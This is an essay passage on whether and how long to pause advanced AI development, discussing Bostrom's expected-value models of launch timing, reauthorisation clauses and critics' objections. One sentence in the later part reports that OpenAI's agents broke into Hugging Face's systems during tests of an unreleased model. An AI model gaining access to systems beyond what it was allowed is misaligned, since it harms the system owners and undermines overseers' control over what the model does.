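Some precautions are as hard to reverse as the dangers they guard against. A ban on a technology might begin as a pause and become permanent stagnation, because its enforcers had built their careers on it or because nobody could show that the technology was safe without breaking the ban. Bostrom's earlier argument suggests that such a halt would probably fail within tens of thousands of years, so stagnation may be less of a worry than the powers used to enforce the ban. Inspectors with the right to enter any laboratory, or officers with the tools for preventive policing, could keep those powers after the emergency and use them against political opponents.

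The deployment example can include the possibility that a pause never ends. Suppose the technology is 99 per cent likely to be safe. Deploying it immediately is worth 99 − 10 = 89, and waiting is worth 99 − 5 = 94. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the pause never ends, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 99 − 5 = 84.1, and the developers should deploy. The break-even chance is about 5 per cent. But with the original 10 per cent chance of disaster, waiting would still be the best choice even if the pause were 90 per cent likely to become permanent. The danger of an endless pause therefore matters most for technologies that are probably safe.

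*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that important international laws and treaties should contain reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse unless governments renew them. This protects against a bad rule lasting forever but makes it easier to lose a good one. A treaty with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. Whether a rule lapses or continues by default should depend on which mistake people could correct. If a ban on making mirror bacteria lapsed by accident, a single release might be irreversible, so that ban should continue until governments repeal it. Emergency powers to watch or detain people should end automatically, because governments can reinstate them but citizens may be unable to revoke them.

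### The dispute over pausing AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that countries should enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities that support it and research into better algorithms. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Others would support an indefinite moratorium if the risk were much lower, because even a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone seems an outrageous gamble.

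In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that going without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with good aims might cure diseases, reverse ageing and reduce other existential risks. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

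His simplest calculation concerns only people alive now. Without superintelligence, he gives them an average of 40 more years. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom has explained that the 97 per cent is not a level of risk he considers acceptable. The calculation ignores how the years are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth, and his later models include some of these things.

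Bostrom also gives no weight to future generations in these models. He had noted this exception in 2003 and here develops it at length. It explains how he could recommend accepting a delay of millions of years for a little extra safety, yet later publish a paper in favour of moving fast. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question in terms of minimising existential risk as well, but left this for future work.

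A rough calculation shows how much the choice of standpoint matters. Suppose that safety research reduces the chance of a disastrous launch by a tenth each year. If the chance is now 50 per cent, a year's delay lowers it to 45 per cent and raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of 10 per cent. People with 40 years left on average have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, so for them waiting is worthwhile. Once the chance of disaster has fallen to 20 per cent, another year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent. This relative gain of 2.5 per cent only equals their risk of dying, so they no longer have a reason to wait. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future should instead compare the gain with the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. The last column assumes that this chance is 0.1 per cent,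 an invented figure.

| Chance of a disastrous launch today | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Almost none | Nearly 30 years |
| 50 per cent | About 9 years | Nearly 40 years |

From the long-term standpoint, one should wait until the chance of disaster has fallen to about 1 per cent. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes similar reasoning, in which a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The long-term figure depends heavily on the other dangers. If the world would otherwise face a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe every year, the best delay would be much shorter.

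In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay also depends on how quickly safety research advances. If it advances very fast, a short delay is enough. If it advances very slowly, waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime, so he again favours an early launch, unless the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, in which case it is best never to launch. The longest delays come between these extremes, when research is slow but still useful. Giving less weight to years in the distant future generally lengthens the delay, because the promised centuries of extra life then count for less. For most of the settings he tried, the best delay was under ten years.

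For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers can build AGI, then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. In terms of quasi-option value, the pause would come when researchers could learn most, because they would have the actual system to study. The temptation to deploy would also be greatest then, and the plan assumes that a system is safe to keep and test before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests of an unreleased model, so the dangerous step may come before what a company calls deployment.

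*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström took it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's online discussion expected people to quote the surgery comparison in support of going faster and leave out the moral and practical assumptions behind the calculations. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the narrow standpoint as the correct one or as his own view all things considered, but thought it worth examining separately because it could be one part of a more plausible ethical view. That is a fair reason to publish the analysis, but it also means the paper does not give Bostrom's overall judgment on whether to pause.

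Bostrom warns in his paper's abstract that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For instance, a pause that bound only the most careful companies would let the others take the lead. A pause on training that let companies keep stockpiling chips might end in a sudden jump in capability, leaving less time to respond. And if governments paused without funding any safety research, they would be like the developers who pay 5 and learn nothing. Before a pause begins, its supporters can say what they expect to learn, who will do the work, and what result would lead them to end or extend it.
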